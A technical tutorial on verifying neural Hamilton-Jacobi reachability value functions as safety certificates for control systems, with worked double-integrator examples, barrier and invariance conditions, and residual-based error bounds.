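# Exact verification of neural reachability value functions as safety certificates

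## What is a reachability value function, and why prove anything about a learned one?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a method from control theory for finding the states from which a controller can keep a system safe indefinitely. A system that has not yet failed may already be unable to avoid failure. For example, a car heading for a wall five metres away at 20 metres per second cannot brake in time. A reachability value function gives every state a number whose sign shows whether the controller can still avoid failure. The method is named after the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the partial differential equation that the value function solves.

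Engineers mostly want these functions for safety filters, which are programs that sit between the machine and another controller, such as a human pilot or a reinforcement learning policy. The filter passes on a proposed action if the value function marks it as safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe one. It can be used without knowing how the other controller works, but the sign of the value function must be right at every state the machine may visit. Ensuring this took careful numerical work when people computed value functions on grids. It became harder once they began to train neural networks instead, because a network can be wrong anywhere between its training samples.

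### The function and its equation

Write x for the state of the system (positions, speeds, angles), u for the control and d for a disturbance such as wind or a hostile second aircraft. The state changes at the rate x' = f(x, u, d), and both u and d have limits. A constraint function h encodes the safety rule: h(x) ≤ 0 when the state meets the constraint now. For an obstacle of radius r, h can be r minus the distance to its centre. The value function V* is then

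V*(x) = sup over disturbance strategies, inf over controls, sup over times t ≥ 0, of h(x(t)).

The innermost term is the worst value of h along one trajectory. The control is chosen to minimize this value, and the disturbance is chosen to maximize it. The disturbance may depend on what the control has done so far, but not on what it will do next. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, call such a rule for choosing the disturbance a nonanticipative strategy.

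If V*(x) ≤ 0, the control can keep the system within the constraint forever. If V*(x) > 0, it cannot. The states with V* at or below a level c form a sublevel set, and the level that usually matters is 0. The 0-sublevel set of V* is the largest region inside the constraint that the control can hold against every disturbance, which Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, call the viability kernel. (They use the opposite sign, with positive values for safety, as do many others in the field. The two conventions agree once every sign flips.)

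Where V* is continuous, it solves the stationary Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

max{ h(x) − V(x), H(x, ∇V(x)) } = 0,

in which the Hamiltonian H(x, p) = min over u, max over d, of p·f(x, u, d). With p = ∇V, the Hamiltonian is the rate at which V changes when the control pushes it down as hard as it can and the disturbance pushes it up. The equation holds two inequalities and a condition that ties them together. First, h − V ≤ 0: the worst violation over all time cannot be smaller than the violation now. Then H ≤ 0: some control can stop V from rising, whatever the disturbance does. And at every state at least one of the two terms is zero. Where V = h, the worst moment is the present one. Where V > h, the worst is still to come, and V stays constant while the system moves towards it under best play.

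The stationary equation has solutions other than V*. On a bounded region, any constant at least as large as the largest h also solves it, because a constant has zero gradient. This is one reason most numerical methods start from a finite horizon. They define V(x, τ) as the worst violation within the next τ seconds, set V(x, 0) = h(x), and replace H with H − ∂V/∂τ in the equation.

V* also has kinks, where ∇V does not exist. Because V* is a worst case over time, the worst moment can jump from the start of the trajectory to a later point as the starting state moves, and the slope of V* jumps with it. A viscosity solution satisfies the equation in a weaker sense at these points. It replaces the missing gradient with the gradients of smooth functions that touch V there from above or below, and each kind must satisfy one inequality. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen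 and colleagues, 2026) points out that over an infinite horizon V* need not even be continuous.

### A system small enough to solve by hand

The double integrator is a cart on a straight track. Its position is x1, its velocity is x2, and the control is its acceleration:

x1' = x2, x2' = u, |u| ≤ 1, with the constraint |x1| ≤ 1, so h(x) = |x1| − 1.

There is no disturbance. Suppose the cart moves to the right, x2 ≥ 0. The best it can do is brake with u = −1. It then stops after x2 seconds, having covered x2²/2, and can stay where it stopped. Its furthest point to the right is x1 + x2²/2, and no control can make that smaller. Its furthest point to the left is the place where it started. Therefore, for x2 ≥ 0,

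V*(x) = max(−x1, x1 + x2²/2) − 1,

and for x2 < 0 the mirror image holds, V*(x1, x2) = V*(−x1, −x2). At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1.2 the cart is well inside the track, with h = −0.5. But it needs 0.72 to stop and has 0.5 left, so V* = 0.22 and the state is doomed.

The equation is easy to check, since here H(x, p) = p1·x2 − |p2|. Where the second term in the maximum is larger, ∇V* = (1, x2), so H = x2 − x2 = 0. Where the first is larger, V* = h and ∇V* = (−1, 0), so H = −x2 ≤ 0. The two pieces meet along the curve x1 = −x2²/4, where the gradient jumps, so the value function has a kink even in one of the simplest control problems.

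For x2 ≥ 0, the safe set is the set of states with −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 − x2²/2, so x2 runs from 0 to 2. Integrating the width 2 − x2²/2 over that range gives an area of 8/3. Both halves together have area 16/3, which is two thirds of the area of the box |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 2. The set has sharp corners at (−1, 2) and (1, −2), where the kink crosses its boundary.

The same integral gives an area of (16/3)(1 + c)^(3/2) for the sublevel set at level c. If a learned function lies 0.1 below V* everywhere, its 0-sublevel set is the set V* ≤ 0.1, which has area 6.15 instead of 5.33. This set is 15% too large, and the cart will leave the track from every added state.

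### From grids to networks

Few systems allow such a solution by hand. The classical alternative is to store V on a grid of states and step the equation forward in τ until V stops changing. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per axis, two variables need 10,000 points. Six need 10^12, which take eight terabytes to store a single copy of V at eight bytes per point. Finer grids also force shorter time steps. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six state variables on standard hardware. Their example, a five-variable model of a car on a race track, uses a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million, with only 13 values for the speed.

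A grid solution is also an approximation. Solanki and colleagues note that the kinks cause numerical errors even in high-order schemes, and that it is hard to predict how fine a grid has to be. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) accounts for this error with an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the value function, but the algorithm still needs a finite grid over the state space.

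Neural networks can represent the value function without a grid. The best-known method is DeepReach, by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) describes a typical run. The network takes a state and a time and returns a value; it has three layers of 512 neurons with sine activations. Each training step draws 65,000 random points, computes the network's derivatives there by automatic differentiation, and inserts them into the equation. The left side should equal zero, and its difference from zero is called the residual. The training step adjusts the weights to reduce the residual. Training starts from the known values at the end of the horizon and works backwards in time. The procedure does not require the number of points to grow exponentially with the dimension, and researchers have used it on a quadrotor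 with 13 state variables.

### Why a small average loss is not enough

The usual training loss is an average over sampled points, and it can be tiny even when the function is badly wrong somewhere. With six state variables, a faulty region that spans 2% of the range on each axis fills 0.02^6 of the space, or 6.4 × 10^-11. A run of 100,000 steps with 65,000 points each draws 6.5 billion points. On average 0.4 of them fall into that region, and more likely than not, none do. An error of 1 throughout the region adds less than a ten-billionth to the average over the whole space.

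Hofgard proves that the network approaches the true value function everywhere if the largest residual, rather than the average one, goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the equation has a differentiable solution, which is false even for the double integrator, and in practice the largest residual is again only the largest among samples. The approach still helped in his experiment, where one aircraft tries to hit another. After 100,000 epochs of training on an average loss, the network was noticeably inaccurate for aircraft flying towards each other, an important case. A further 1,000 epochs on the largest sampled residual visibly improved it.

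*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors cause unsafe states to be marked safe, using the same kind of pursuit problem, where a fine-grid solution serves as ground truth. DeepReach marked 0.22% of the unsafe states as safe in the three-dimensional version and 1.23% in a six-dimensional one. The paper attributes the errors to the loss, which penalises a residual equally in both directions although only one direction is dangerous.

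Even with rates this small, some aircraft collided when Givens and colleagues used the networks as safety filters, although every flight started from a state that the grid solution had confirmed as safe. Against a pursuer that always turned towards its target, 4.6% of the flights in the three-dimensional version ended in a collision, compared with 17.8% without any filter. In six dimensions, against a learned pursuer, 9.8% of flights ended in a collision with the filter and 16.0% without it. Part of the reason is probably that such a filter steps in only when the state reaches the edge of the learned safe set, where a small error can flip the sign of the value and the evasive manoeuvre also depends on the network's gradient.

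### A robot dog that left its safe set

A legged robot provides an example of such an error. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot dog to run fast between obstacles, along with a value network that predicts when the running policy will fail. When the network predicts failure, a second policy takes over to save the robot. They trained the network on recorded trajectories of the running policy, using a reduced set of observations, so it estimates the value under one fixed policy π instead of under the best control. In the pure avoidance case, this policy value, V^π(x), is the largest h along the trajectory that π produces from x. It is never below V*, so any state that is safe under π is also safe under the best control.

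Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, examined a value network made by this method. Their version of the task has five state variables: the dog's speed, and two coordinates each for the goal and one obstacle. The dog must keep a minimum distance from the obstacle. They chose a start state from which the policy violates this constraint and tracked the network's output along the trajectory. The output is negative at the start, which classifies the state as safe, but it rises and is positive by the time the dog comes too close to the obstacle.

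A true policy value cannot rise through zero as the dog moves, because V^π is the maximum of h over the rest of the trajectory, and that maximum can only stay the same or fall. The rise of the network's value through zero alone proves that the system can leave the network's 0-sublevel set, so that set is not a safe set.

Yang and colleagues chose this trajectory because it ended badly, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. It also doesn't show whether the rescue policy, which would have taken over once the value turned positive, could still have saved the dog. But one exception is enough to disprove a claim about all states in a set. Their own network, which they had trained until a solver could verify it, stays positive along the whole trajectory.

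### What a verifier returns

In the dog's case, people had to pick a revealing start state themselves, but a verifier searches for one. It takes the network, a model of the system, a region of states and a claim about all of them, then looks for a state that breaks the claim. For a value function, the claim is that every state in the sublevel set meets the constraint and that the system, once in the set, stays there.

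If the verifier shows that no state in the region violates the claim, it has proved the claim for the whole region, including states that training never sampled. If it finds a violating state, it returns that state as a counterexample, and training can continue from there. It may also reach its time limit without an answer, in which case the network may be good or bad. This can happen even with small problems. Yang and colleagues report that checking a fairly small value network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours on an ordinary computer.

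A solver is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every true claim and refute every false one. Many solvers are sound but incomplete. For example, if the true maximum of some quantity over a region is −0.1, a solver that can only establish that the quantity stays below 0.3 cannot prove the true claim that it stays below zero. Incompleteness wastes time and may leave us without a usable certificate. Unsoundness is far worse for a safety filter, because an unsound solver can approve a set from which the machine will crash.

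Statistical verification gives a weaker guarantee than a proof over all states. Wang and colleagues simulated a million random starts for two seconds each and concluded with near certainty that at most 1% of a learned safe set was unsafe within that time. This bound allows some failures in the set and holds only for starts drawn the same way, whereas a proof rules out failure from every start in the set.

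## Which conditions make a learned value function a proof of safety?

A solver checks conditions on single states because it cannot follow infinitely many trajectories for an unlimited time. Two conditions together are enough to rule out a violation at any later time, and neither involves the true value function V*.

### One step at a time

The argument is simplest in discrete time, where a fixed control policy π takes the state x_t to the next state x_{t+1} = f_π(x_t). Let V be any function of the state, such as a trained network. The conditions are

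constraint satisfaction: if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0;

forward invariance: if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f_π(x)) ≤ 0.

Suppose the system starts at a state with V(x_0) ≤ 0. Whenever V(x_t) ≤ 0, forward invariance gives V(x_{t+1}) ≤ 0. By induction, V(x_t) ≤ 0 at every step, so constraint satisfaction gives h(x_t) ≤ 0 at every step. The proof does not depend on how V was obtained, so a network that approximates V* poorly still certifies its own sublevel set if it satisfies both conditions.

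Yang and colleagues call the two conditions necessary as well as sufficient. They are necessary only in the sense that every safe state belongs to some set that meets both, such as the largest safe set. A set can consist entirely of safe states and still not be forward invariant. For the cart on the track (the double integrator), consider the square |x1| ≤ 0.5, |x2| ≤ 0.5. The cart can stop in time from every state in the square, at worst at position 0.625. But from (0.5, 0.5) it must leave the square before it can stop, so the square is not invariant. A counterexample to forward invariance therefore shows that the set has the wrong shape, but the state itself may be safe.

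The value function of a fixed policy also satisfies the equation V(x) = max{h(x), V(f_π(x))}, and both conditions follow from it. Yang and colleagues verify the conditions rather than the equation, because the slightest approximation error in the network breaks the equation, making exact verification almost impossible. The conditions are inequalities, which can hold with enough margin to tolerate small errors.

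### When time is continuous

In continuous time there is no next state, so the rate of change of V takes its place. Assume for now that V is differentiable; networks with kinks need a separate treatment. A trajectory can leave the set V ≤ 0 only through the surface V = 0, so it should be enough that the control can stop V from rising there. This is the boundary condition:

H(x, ∇V(x)) ≤ 0 wherever V(x) = 0.

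Mitio Nagumo published the theorem behind it in German in 1942, and *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) provides an English version. According to the survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), the researchers who introduced barrier certificates decades later seem to have rediscovered it independently. In Wang and colleagues' version for systems with a control, a closed set is invariant exactly when, at every boundary point, some control makes the velocity tangent to the set or directed into it. For a set of the form V ≤ 0, those are the velocities with ∇V·f ≤ 0, provided that ∇V is nonzero everywhere on the surface V = 0. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) states this proviso in the standard terminology, requiring 0 to be a regular value of V.

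A system with one state variable that always moves to the right, x' = 1, shows why the proviso is needed. If V(x) = x³, the set V ≤ 0 is x ≤ 0, and its only boundary point is zero. The gradient 3x² vanishes there, so V changes at rate zero and the boundary condition holds, but the system still moves through zero at speed 1 and leaves the set.

Most verifiers check a stronger condition, the one that defines a control barrier function:

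H(x, ∇V(x)) ≤ −αV(x) wherever V(x) ≤ 0,

with a constant α > 0. (The general definition allows any strictly increasing function that passes through zero in place of multiplication by α.) On the surface the right side is zero, and the boundary condition returns. Inside the set the right side is positive, so V may rise, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. To see that it never gets there, multiply V by e^(αt). Along a trajectory whose control meets the condition, the product changes at the rate e^(αt)(V' + αV) ≤ 0, so

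V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−αt) V(x(0)).

If V is negative at the start, it stays negative. This argument does not use the gradient proviso. The barrier condition already rules out V = x³, because just left of zero the rate 3x² exceeds α|x|³.

The proviso is still needed for trajectories that start exactly on the surface. For example, with x' = 1 and V = x², the set V ≤ 0 contains only the point zero. Both conditions hold there, but the system leaves the set immediately. Wang and colleagues note that one can instead rule out such cases by also requiring the inequality on a slightly larger open region around the set.

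The barrier condition covers the whole interior as well as the surface, which avoids a problem with checking the boundary condition numerically. A solver can test V = 0 only up to a tolerance, so it has to consider all states with V close to zero. If a function satisfies the boundary condition with H = 0 at some boundary point but H is slightly positive just inside it, the solver will report the interior state as a violation, although nothing is wrong there. The barrier condition permits that state because −αV is positive. It also helps training, since random samples often land inside the set but land exactly on the surface with probability zero. The function that the network is meant to learn, V*, still satisfies this stronger condition for every α, because H ≤ 0 wherever V* is smooth.

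Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) are an exception to this preference. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, they break the network into linear pieces and examine them one by one. They check the boundary condition because they then need to examine only the pieces that touch the boundary.

### From a condition to a query

To search for a counterexample, a solver needs the negation of each condition:

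V(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) > 0;

V(x) ≤ 0 and H(x, ∇V(x)) > −αV(x).

If neither has a solution, the set is certified. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) merges the discrete-time pair into one set of violating states, those with V(x) ≤ 0 and max{h(x), V(f_π(x))} > 0. The function is valid exactly when this set is empty. The maximum is positive if either term is, so the merged query can also be split in two. Solanki and colleagues split their own query this way to run the parts in parallel.

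The mixed-integer linear programs that Yang and colleagues use cannot express the strict sign ">", only "≥". With "≥", a state whose successor lands exactly on V = 0 counts as a violation even though it isn't one. The check therefore loses some completeness but remains sound.

The barrier query still contains a minimum over controls and a maximum over disturbances inside H, and the minimum is harder to handle. A violation is a state at which some disturbance defeats every control. The solver can search for such a disturbance by treating d as an extra unknown and looking for a pair (x, d). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, handle disturbances this way in discrete time, by searching a box that covers states and disturbances together. The solver can't treat u the same way, because proving a violation means ruling out every control,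 and no single value of u does that. The minimum over u must therefore be eliminated before the search starts.

It goes easily when the dynamics are affine in the inputs,

f(x, u, d) = a(x) + B(x)u + C(x)d,

and each input has its own fixed limits, |u_i| ≤ U_i and |d_j| ≤ D_j. With p = ∇V, the rate p·f is then linear in each input, and a linear function on an interval is smallest at one end and largest at the other. The best control sets every u_i to whichever limit lowers V, and the worst disturbance does the reverse:

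H(x, p) = p·a(x) − Σ U_i |p·b_i(x)| + Σ D_j |p·c_j(x)|,

where b_i and c_j are the columns of B and C. A box of four controls has 16 corners, but the formula needs only four absolute values for them. Li and colleagues allow any convex polytope of controls and take the best value over its corners.

Checking only the corners is less reliable when an input enters nonlinearly, say through a sine, because the best control may then lie between its limits. The solver can then underestimate what the control can do, which makes the check incomplete but still sound. For a disturbance, checking only the corners makes the check unsound, because it can miss a worst case between the limits. Leaving the disturbance d as an unknown in the query avoids this problem.

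The limits on the control matter as much as the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues recall that for a smooth V and unlimited control, the condition can fail only at points with V = 0 where the control has no influence on V (p·b_i = 0 for every i) and p·a > 0. Wherever the control does influence V, enough force would push V down. A set that passes with unlimited force can still fail with real actuators, whose force is limited.

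One mismatch remains. Verifiers based on bounds work on boxes, while the set V ≤ 0 has a curved edge. Li and colleagues warn that proving the rate condition over an entire box is likely to fail even for a valid function, because the condition has no reason to hold outside the set. They turn "if V ≤ 0, then H + αV ≤ 0" into an "or" that must hold at every state in the box:

V(x) > 0 or H(x, ∇V(x)) + αV(x) ≤ 0.

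The solver cuts the box into smaller ones and can drop a small box as soon as one of the alternatives holds throughout it. If neither does, it cuts that box again. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) write the whole task as one formula of this kind, which requires that every state that meets the constraint satisfies the "or" above and every state that violates it has V > 0. Earlier work gave the negation of such a formula to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true.

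### Leaving through the side of the box

The proof covers only states inside the box. If the set V ≤ 0 extends past a side of the box, the system can leave through that side while V is still negative, after which the proof no longer applies.

One remedy is to choose a box large enough that V > 0 on all its sides, so that the whole set lies inside. Li and colleagues assume this for barrier functions. Such a large box is not always practical, for instance when the model is accurate only up to a certain speed. For their stability certificates, which have the same problem, they add a condition instead. In discrete time, every state in the set must have its successor in the box. In continuous time, wherever V ≤ 0 on a side, the velocity must not point out of the box. This requires x_i' ≤ 0 on the side where x_i is at its upper limit, and x_i' ≥ 0 on the opposite side. A system with n state variables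 has 2n sides to check. If the query leaves the control open, a single control must satisfy both the barrier condition and the side condition.

For the cart, whether the part of the safe set inside the box is invariant depends on where the box's sides are. Suppose a proof covers only speeds up to 1. The safe set continues past the side x2 = 1, where the condition for staying in the box is x2' = u ≤ 0. Braking satisfies this condition and is also the right control for V*, so the part of the safe set inside the box is invariant. If the box has a side at x1 = 0.5, the condition there is x1' = x2 ≤ 0, which fails at (0.5, 0.1), a state with V* = −0.495. No control can keep the cart in the box from that state, because x1' does not depend on u, so the part of the safe set inside this box is not invariant.

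### A query worked in full

For the cart, the candidate V(x) = x1² + x2² − 1 has the unit disc as its sublevel set. If the box is |x1| ≤ 1.5, |x2| ≤ 1.5, then V is at least 1.25 on its sides, so the disc lies inside the box and no trajectory in the disc can reach a side.

Constraint satisfaction fails if some state has both x1² + x2² ≤ 1 and |x1| > 1. No state has both, because |x1| > 1 makes x1² + x2² greater than 1.

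For invariance, the gradient is (2x1, 2x2), and the rate of change is 2x1x2 + 2x2u. The control multiplies 2x2, so the best choice is full acceleration against the direction of motion, which gives

H = 2x1x2 − 2|x2| = 2|x2|(x1·sign(x2) − 1).

A violation would need H > −αV at a state in the disc. There |x1| ≤ 1, so the bracket is at most zero and H ≤ 0, while −αV ≥ 0. No state satisfies the query for any α, which completes the proof. The gradient on the circle has length 2, so the proof also covers starts on the boundary. The disc has area π and the true safe set has area 16/3, so the certificate covers 59% of the safe set.

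This certificate depends on the input limits. If the cart could brake only half as hard, H would be 2|x2|(x1·sign(x2) − 0.5). At (0.8, 0.6), on the edge of the disc, H would then be +0.36, so the certificate would fail.

A solver that only cuts boxes and compares bounds can never finish this proof, although a person can do it in three lines. The solver fails at (1, 0), where V, H and h are all zero. Any small box around this point contains states inside the disc, where V < 0, and states just outside it, such as (1.001, 0), where H = 0 and V > 0, so H + αV > 0. Neither alternative of the "or" therefore holds throughout the box, and this remains true after every further cut.

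Tilting the disc a little solves this. Take

V(x) = x1² + 0.5·x1x2 + x2² − 0.9.

Its sublevel set is an ellipse that keeps |x1| below 0.98, and the best rate is −0.45 or lower everywhere on its boundary. Both conditions now hold with a margin, so a solver with tight enough bounds can finish after finitely many cuts. In exchange, the set is slightly smaller, with 55% of the true safe area. The margin also helps against disturbances. If a gust can add up to 0.3 to the cart's acceleration in either direction, the ellipse still passes, but the disc fails because its best rate at (0.8, 0.6) becomes +0.12.

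### A given policy, or any control at all?

The discrete-time conditions at the start of this section use a fixed policy π, whereas the Hamiltonian uses the best control at each state, so the two support different claims. Wang and colleagues call a set forward invariant if a given controller keeps the system in it, and control invariant if some control can keep it there.

The disc is control invariant because the policy u = −x1 keeps the cart in it. Under this policy, the rate is 2x1x2 − 2x1x2 = 0, so V stays constant and the cart's state travels around a circle. Verification of the same disc fails for the policy u = −x2, which brakes in proportion to speed, because the rate at (0.8, 0.6) is 2·0.6·(0.8 − 0.6) = 0.24. This result is correct for that policy, under which the cart would roll on to position 1.4 and leave the track. But V is still a valid certificate, because u = −x1 keeps the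 cart in the disc. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to earlier verifiers that tested a neural barrier function with one nominal policy, and their own method decides whether any suitable policy exists.

In discrete time, there is still a good reason to fix the policy. The condition for some control is "the minimum over u of V(f(x, u)) is at most zero", which requires minimising through the network. V(f(x, u)) can have many local minima in u, so checking corners is no longer enough to find the minimum. Yang et al. and Clement et al. both verify a given policy, which removes u from the query.

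A fixed policy also gives a safety filter its fallback. The filter of Clement and colleagues checks whether V ≤ 0 at the state that a proposed action would lead to, and falls back on the verified policy if not. The induction from the start of the section still works. After an accepted action the next state is in the set because the filter checked it, and after a replaced one it is in the set because the solver proved it. (This assumes that the verified model and the real system agree.)

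A proof that a suitable control exists does not supply the controller, which someone still has to build. The usual method is to compute, at each moment, the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition. Wang and colleagues point out that such a control always exists if V is valid, but that the resulting controller is continuous only under additional conditions. Continuity matters at (1, 0) on the disc, where V has rate zero under every control, so the condition allows even full acceleration towards the end of the track. Their theorem therefore assumes that the controller is locally Lipschitz, which limits how sharply the control can change between nearby states. Such a controller cannot accelerate at (1, 0), because it would have to do nearly the same at neighbouring boundary points with x2 > 0, where the condition forbids it.

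### Functions that depend on the remaining time

DeepReach and its relatives learn a function V(x, τ), where τ is the time that remains. The conditions carry over with one extra term:

V(x, τ) ≥ h(x) for all x and all τ from 0 to T;

H(x, ∇V) − ∂V/∂τ ≤ 0 wherever V(x, τ) ≤ 0.

As the system runs, τ falls by one second per second, so V changes at the rate ∇V·f − ∂V/∂τ. Under the best control, this rate is never positive while V ≤ 0. V therefore stays at or below zero until τ reaches zero, and so does h, which lies below V. Starting states where V = 0 and its gradient is zero need the same care as before. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, use this result for systems without disturbance. Givens and colleagues, who include a disturbance, require both inequalities at every state, which gives V ≥ V* everywhere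 and not just a safe sublevel set.

Both groups build the first inequality into the network. The output is h(x) plus τ times a quantity that is always positive, so V ≥ h for any weights. Jang and Xiao use a smoothed h, so their inequality holds only up to the smoothing error. Only the inequality on the rate is left to verify. It has to be checked over time as well as state, which adds one dimension to the box.

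Jang and Xiao also show why the inequality is a better target than the full equation. Suppose there is no disturbance, and a Lipschitz function equals h at τ = 0 and satisfies the equation at almost every point. They prove only that this function is at or below V*, so it can classify states as safe when failure is unavoidable. The equation can fail at the function's kinks, which take up no volume, so a loss on random samples does not measure the error there.

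This kind of certificate is valid only for τ seconds. The cart at x1 = 0.5 with speed 1.2 cannot stop before the end of the track, but under full braking it takes 0.54 seconds to get there, so a correct certificate for half a second will count the state as safe. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) presents this larger safe set as an advantage of a finite horizon, since it can be much bigger than an invariant set. The functions in that paper include a rate γ, which has the same role as α in the barrier condition, and with γ = 0 they reduce to the ordinary value function. The larger set is useful for a task with a known end, such as a landing. A filter that has to run indefinitely cannot use it by resetting the clock, because a state that is safe for the next half second may lead to one that is not. Such a filter needs a V that no longer depends on τ,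 for which the extra term vanishes and the stationary conditions apply.

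## Must the learned function be close to the true one?

The learned function V can meet the conditions for a certified set and still be far from the true function V*, because those conditions do not involve V*. A different kind of proof shows that V lies within some distance ε of V* everywhere, and Solanki and colleagues give a theorem of this kind. Such a proof supports some claims that an invariance proof cannot, but it does not replace one.

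### Valid but inaccurate, accurate but invalid

For the cart, the disc candidate V(x) = x1² + x2² − 1 is a valid certificate, even though it equals 0 at (0, 1), where V* is −0.5. Multiplying V by a large enough constant makes the error as large as one likes. A factor of 1000, for example, changes the value at the origin from −1 to −1000, but the sublevel set stays the same and both conditions still hold, because H scales with the gradient.

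The function V* − 0.01 is accurate to 0.01 everywhere, but its 0-sublevel set is slightly too large. The set contains (1.005, 0), where the cart is already off the track, so the function fails constraint satisfaction. It passes the test of forward invariance because the control can hold V* at or below any level. V* + 0.01 has an error of the same size and passes both tests, so the direction of an error matters as well as its size.

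### From a small residual to a small error

A verifier cannot compare V with V* directly because V* is unknown, but it can bound the residual. Hofgard proved that the error in V goes to zero as the largest residual does, without giving a rate. Solanki and colleagues give an explicit bound on the error.

They work with functions V(x, τ) of the remaining time τ, up to a horizon T. For dynamics that do not change over time, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation can take the form

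∂V/∂τ = max{0, H(x, ∇V)}, with V(x, 0) = h(x).

The maximum with zero is there because more time can only make the worst violation larger. Suppose a solver has proved, for all states and all τ from 0 to T, that

|V(x, 0) − h(x)| ≤ ε1 and |∂V/∂τ − max{0, H(x, ∇V)}| ≤ ε2.

The theorem then states that |V − V*| ≤ ε1 + ε2·τ. (In the paper, which counts clock time t, this is ε1 + ε2(T − t).)

Solanki and colleagues prove this result using the theory of viscosity solutions and two altered problems, one that adds a running cost of ε2 per second and one that subtracts it. If V is differentiable, as their networks with sine activations are, one can also prove it by following trajectories, and that argument is shorter and shows more.

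Start at x0 with τ seconds left, and let the control minimise the rate of change of V at every moment. As the system runs, the remaining time falls, so V changes at a rate of at most H − ∂V/∂τ, whatever the disturbance does. By the residual bound this is at most ε2. After s seconds, therefore,

V(x(s), τ − s) ≤ V(x0, τ) + ε2·s.

Next, hold the state x(s) fixed and compare V there at different remaining times. The residual bound gives ∂V/∂τ ≥ −ε2, so V(x(s), τ − s) is at least V(x(s), 0) − ε2(τ − s), which is at least h(x(s)) − ε1 − ε2(τ − s). Putting the two together,

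h(x(s)) ≤ V(x0, τ) + ε1 + ε2·τ.

This holds for every s up to τ, so V* is at most V + ε1 + ε2·τ. (If the control has to switch infinitely fast, a controller that samples quickly enough comes arbitrarily close to the same bound.)

The argument for the other direction also lets the disturbance pause the system while the remaining time keeps running down. Pausing adds no new states to a trajectory, so it cannot raise the worst h. Where H < 0, the disturbance pauses, and V falls at the rate ∂V/∂τ, which is at most ε2. Where H ≥ 0, it applies the input that raises V most, given the control, and V again falls at a rate of at most ε2. When the time is up, V(x, 0) is at least V(x0, τ) − ε2·τ, so h is at least V(x0, τ) − ε1 − ε2·τ, and no control can avoid a violation of that size.

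The argument differentiates V but never V*, so the kinks of V* do no harm, unlike in Hofgard's theorem.

### Trajectories that leave the checked box

The argument uses the residual bound at every state that a trajectory visits, but a solver checks the bound only inside a box. Solanki and colleagues state the theorem for the whole state space and do not discuss trajectories that leave the box. The bound can be false without a further condition.

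Consider a system with no control that always moves right at speed 1, with the constraint x ≤ 1.5 and the box −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The true value is V*(x, τ) = x + τ − 1.5. Let φ(y) be a smooth function that equals y up to y = 1 and then flattens, without falling or exceeding 1.1. The function V(x, τ) = φ(x + τ) − 1.5 has the right values at τ = 0 and solves the equation exactly throughout the box, so ε1 and ε2 are both zero. But at x = 0.5 with 1.5 seconds left, V is at most −0.4, which marks the state as safe, while V* is 0.5 because the system will reach x = 2 in that time. The state's safety depends on what lies beyond x = 1, and V was checked only inside the box.

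The claim that a state is safe can be repaired in the same way as an invariance proof, by also checking that V > 0 on every side of the box for all τ up to T. Suppose V(x0, τ) ≤ −ε1 − ε2·τ. Under the control from the argument above, V rises by at most ε2 per second, so it never rises above zero and the trajectory cannot touch a side. In the example, V is negative at x = 1, so this check would have failed. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, uses the same approach for stability problems, with a sublevel set that does not touch the edge of the region.

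This does not work for the claim that a state is doomed, because the trajectory may follow any control. The bound must exclude starting states from which the system could reach a side in the time available. In one second, a cart at speed x2 travels at most |x2| + 0.5 and changes its speed by at most 1, so the bound covers only starting states at least that far from the sides.

Nakano (2026), in *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations*, uses a wide enough box for the same purpose. His problem has random noise and sums costs over time instead of taking the worst value, but his bound has the same first two terms: T times the largest residual in the box, plus the largest terminal error. A third term covers trajectories that noise carries out of the box, and shrinks exponentially with the square of the box's width.

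Another assumption in the theorem of Solanki and colleagues is easier to relax. They require the dynamics and the constraint function to be bounded over the whole state space. Their own test case, a double integrator with the function |x|² − 0.5, meets neither requirement. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prove that the value function is the unique continuous viscosity solution under weaker conditions, which the double integrator meets. The system's speed may grow in proportion to |x|, and the constraint function only has to be continuous.

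### How much is an error of 0.243?

The best bound that Solanki and colleagues certified with their solver is ε = 0.243, for the double integrator over one second. They assign 5% of ε to the terminal error and the rest to the residual, so ε1 is about 0.012 and ε2 is about 0.231.

Their example asks which states the system can reach from the disc |x|² ≤ 0.5, with the function |x|² − 0.5 in place of h. The disc's radius is 0.71 at level 0, 0.86 at level 0.243 and 0.51 at level −0.243, so its area changes by 49% in either direction. The reachable set is no longer a disc after one second, so these figures only give a sense of scale, but they show that the certified bound is loose.

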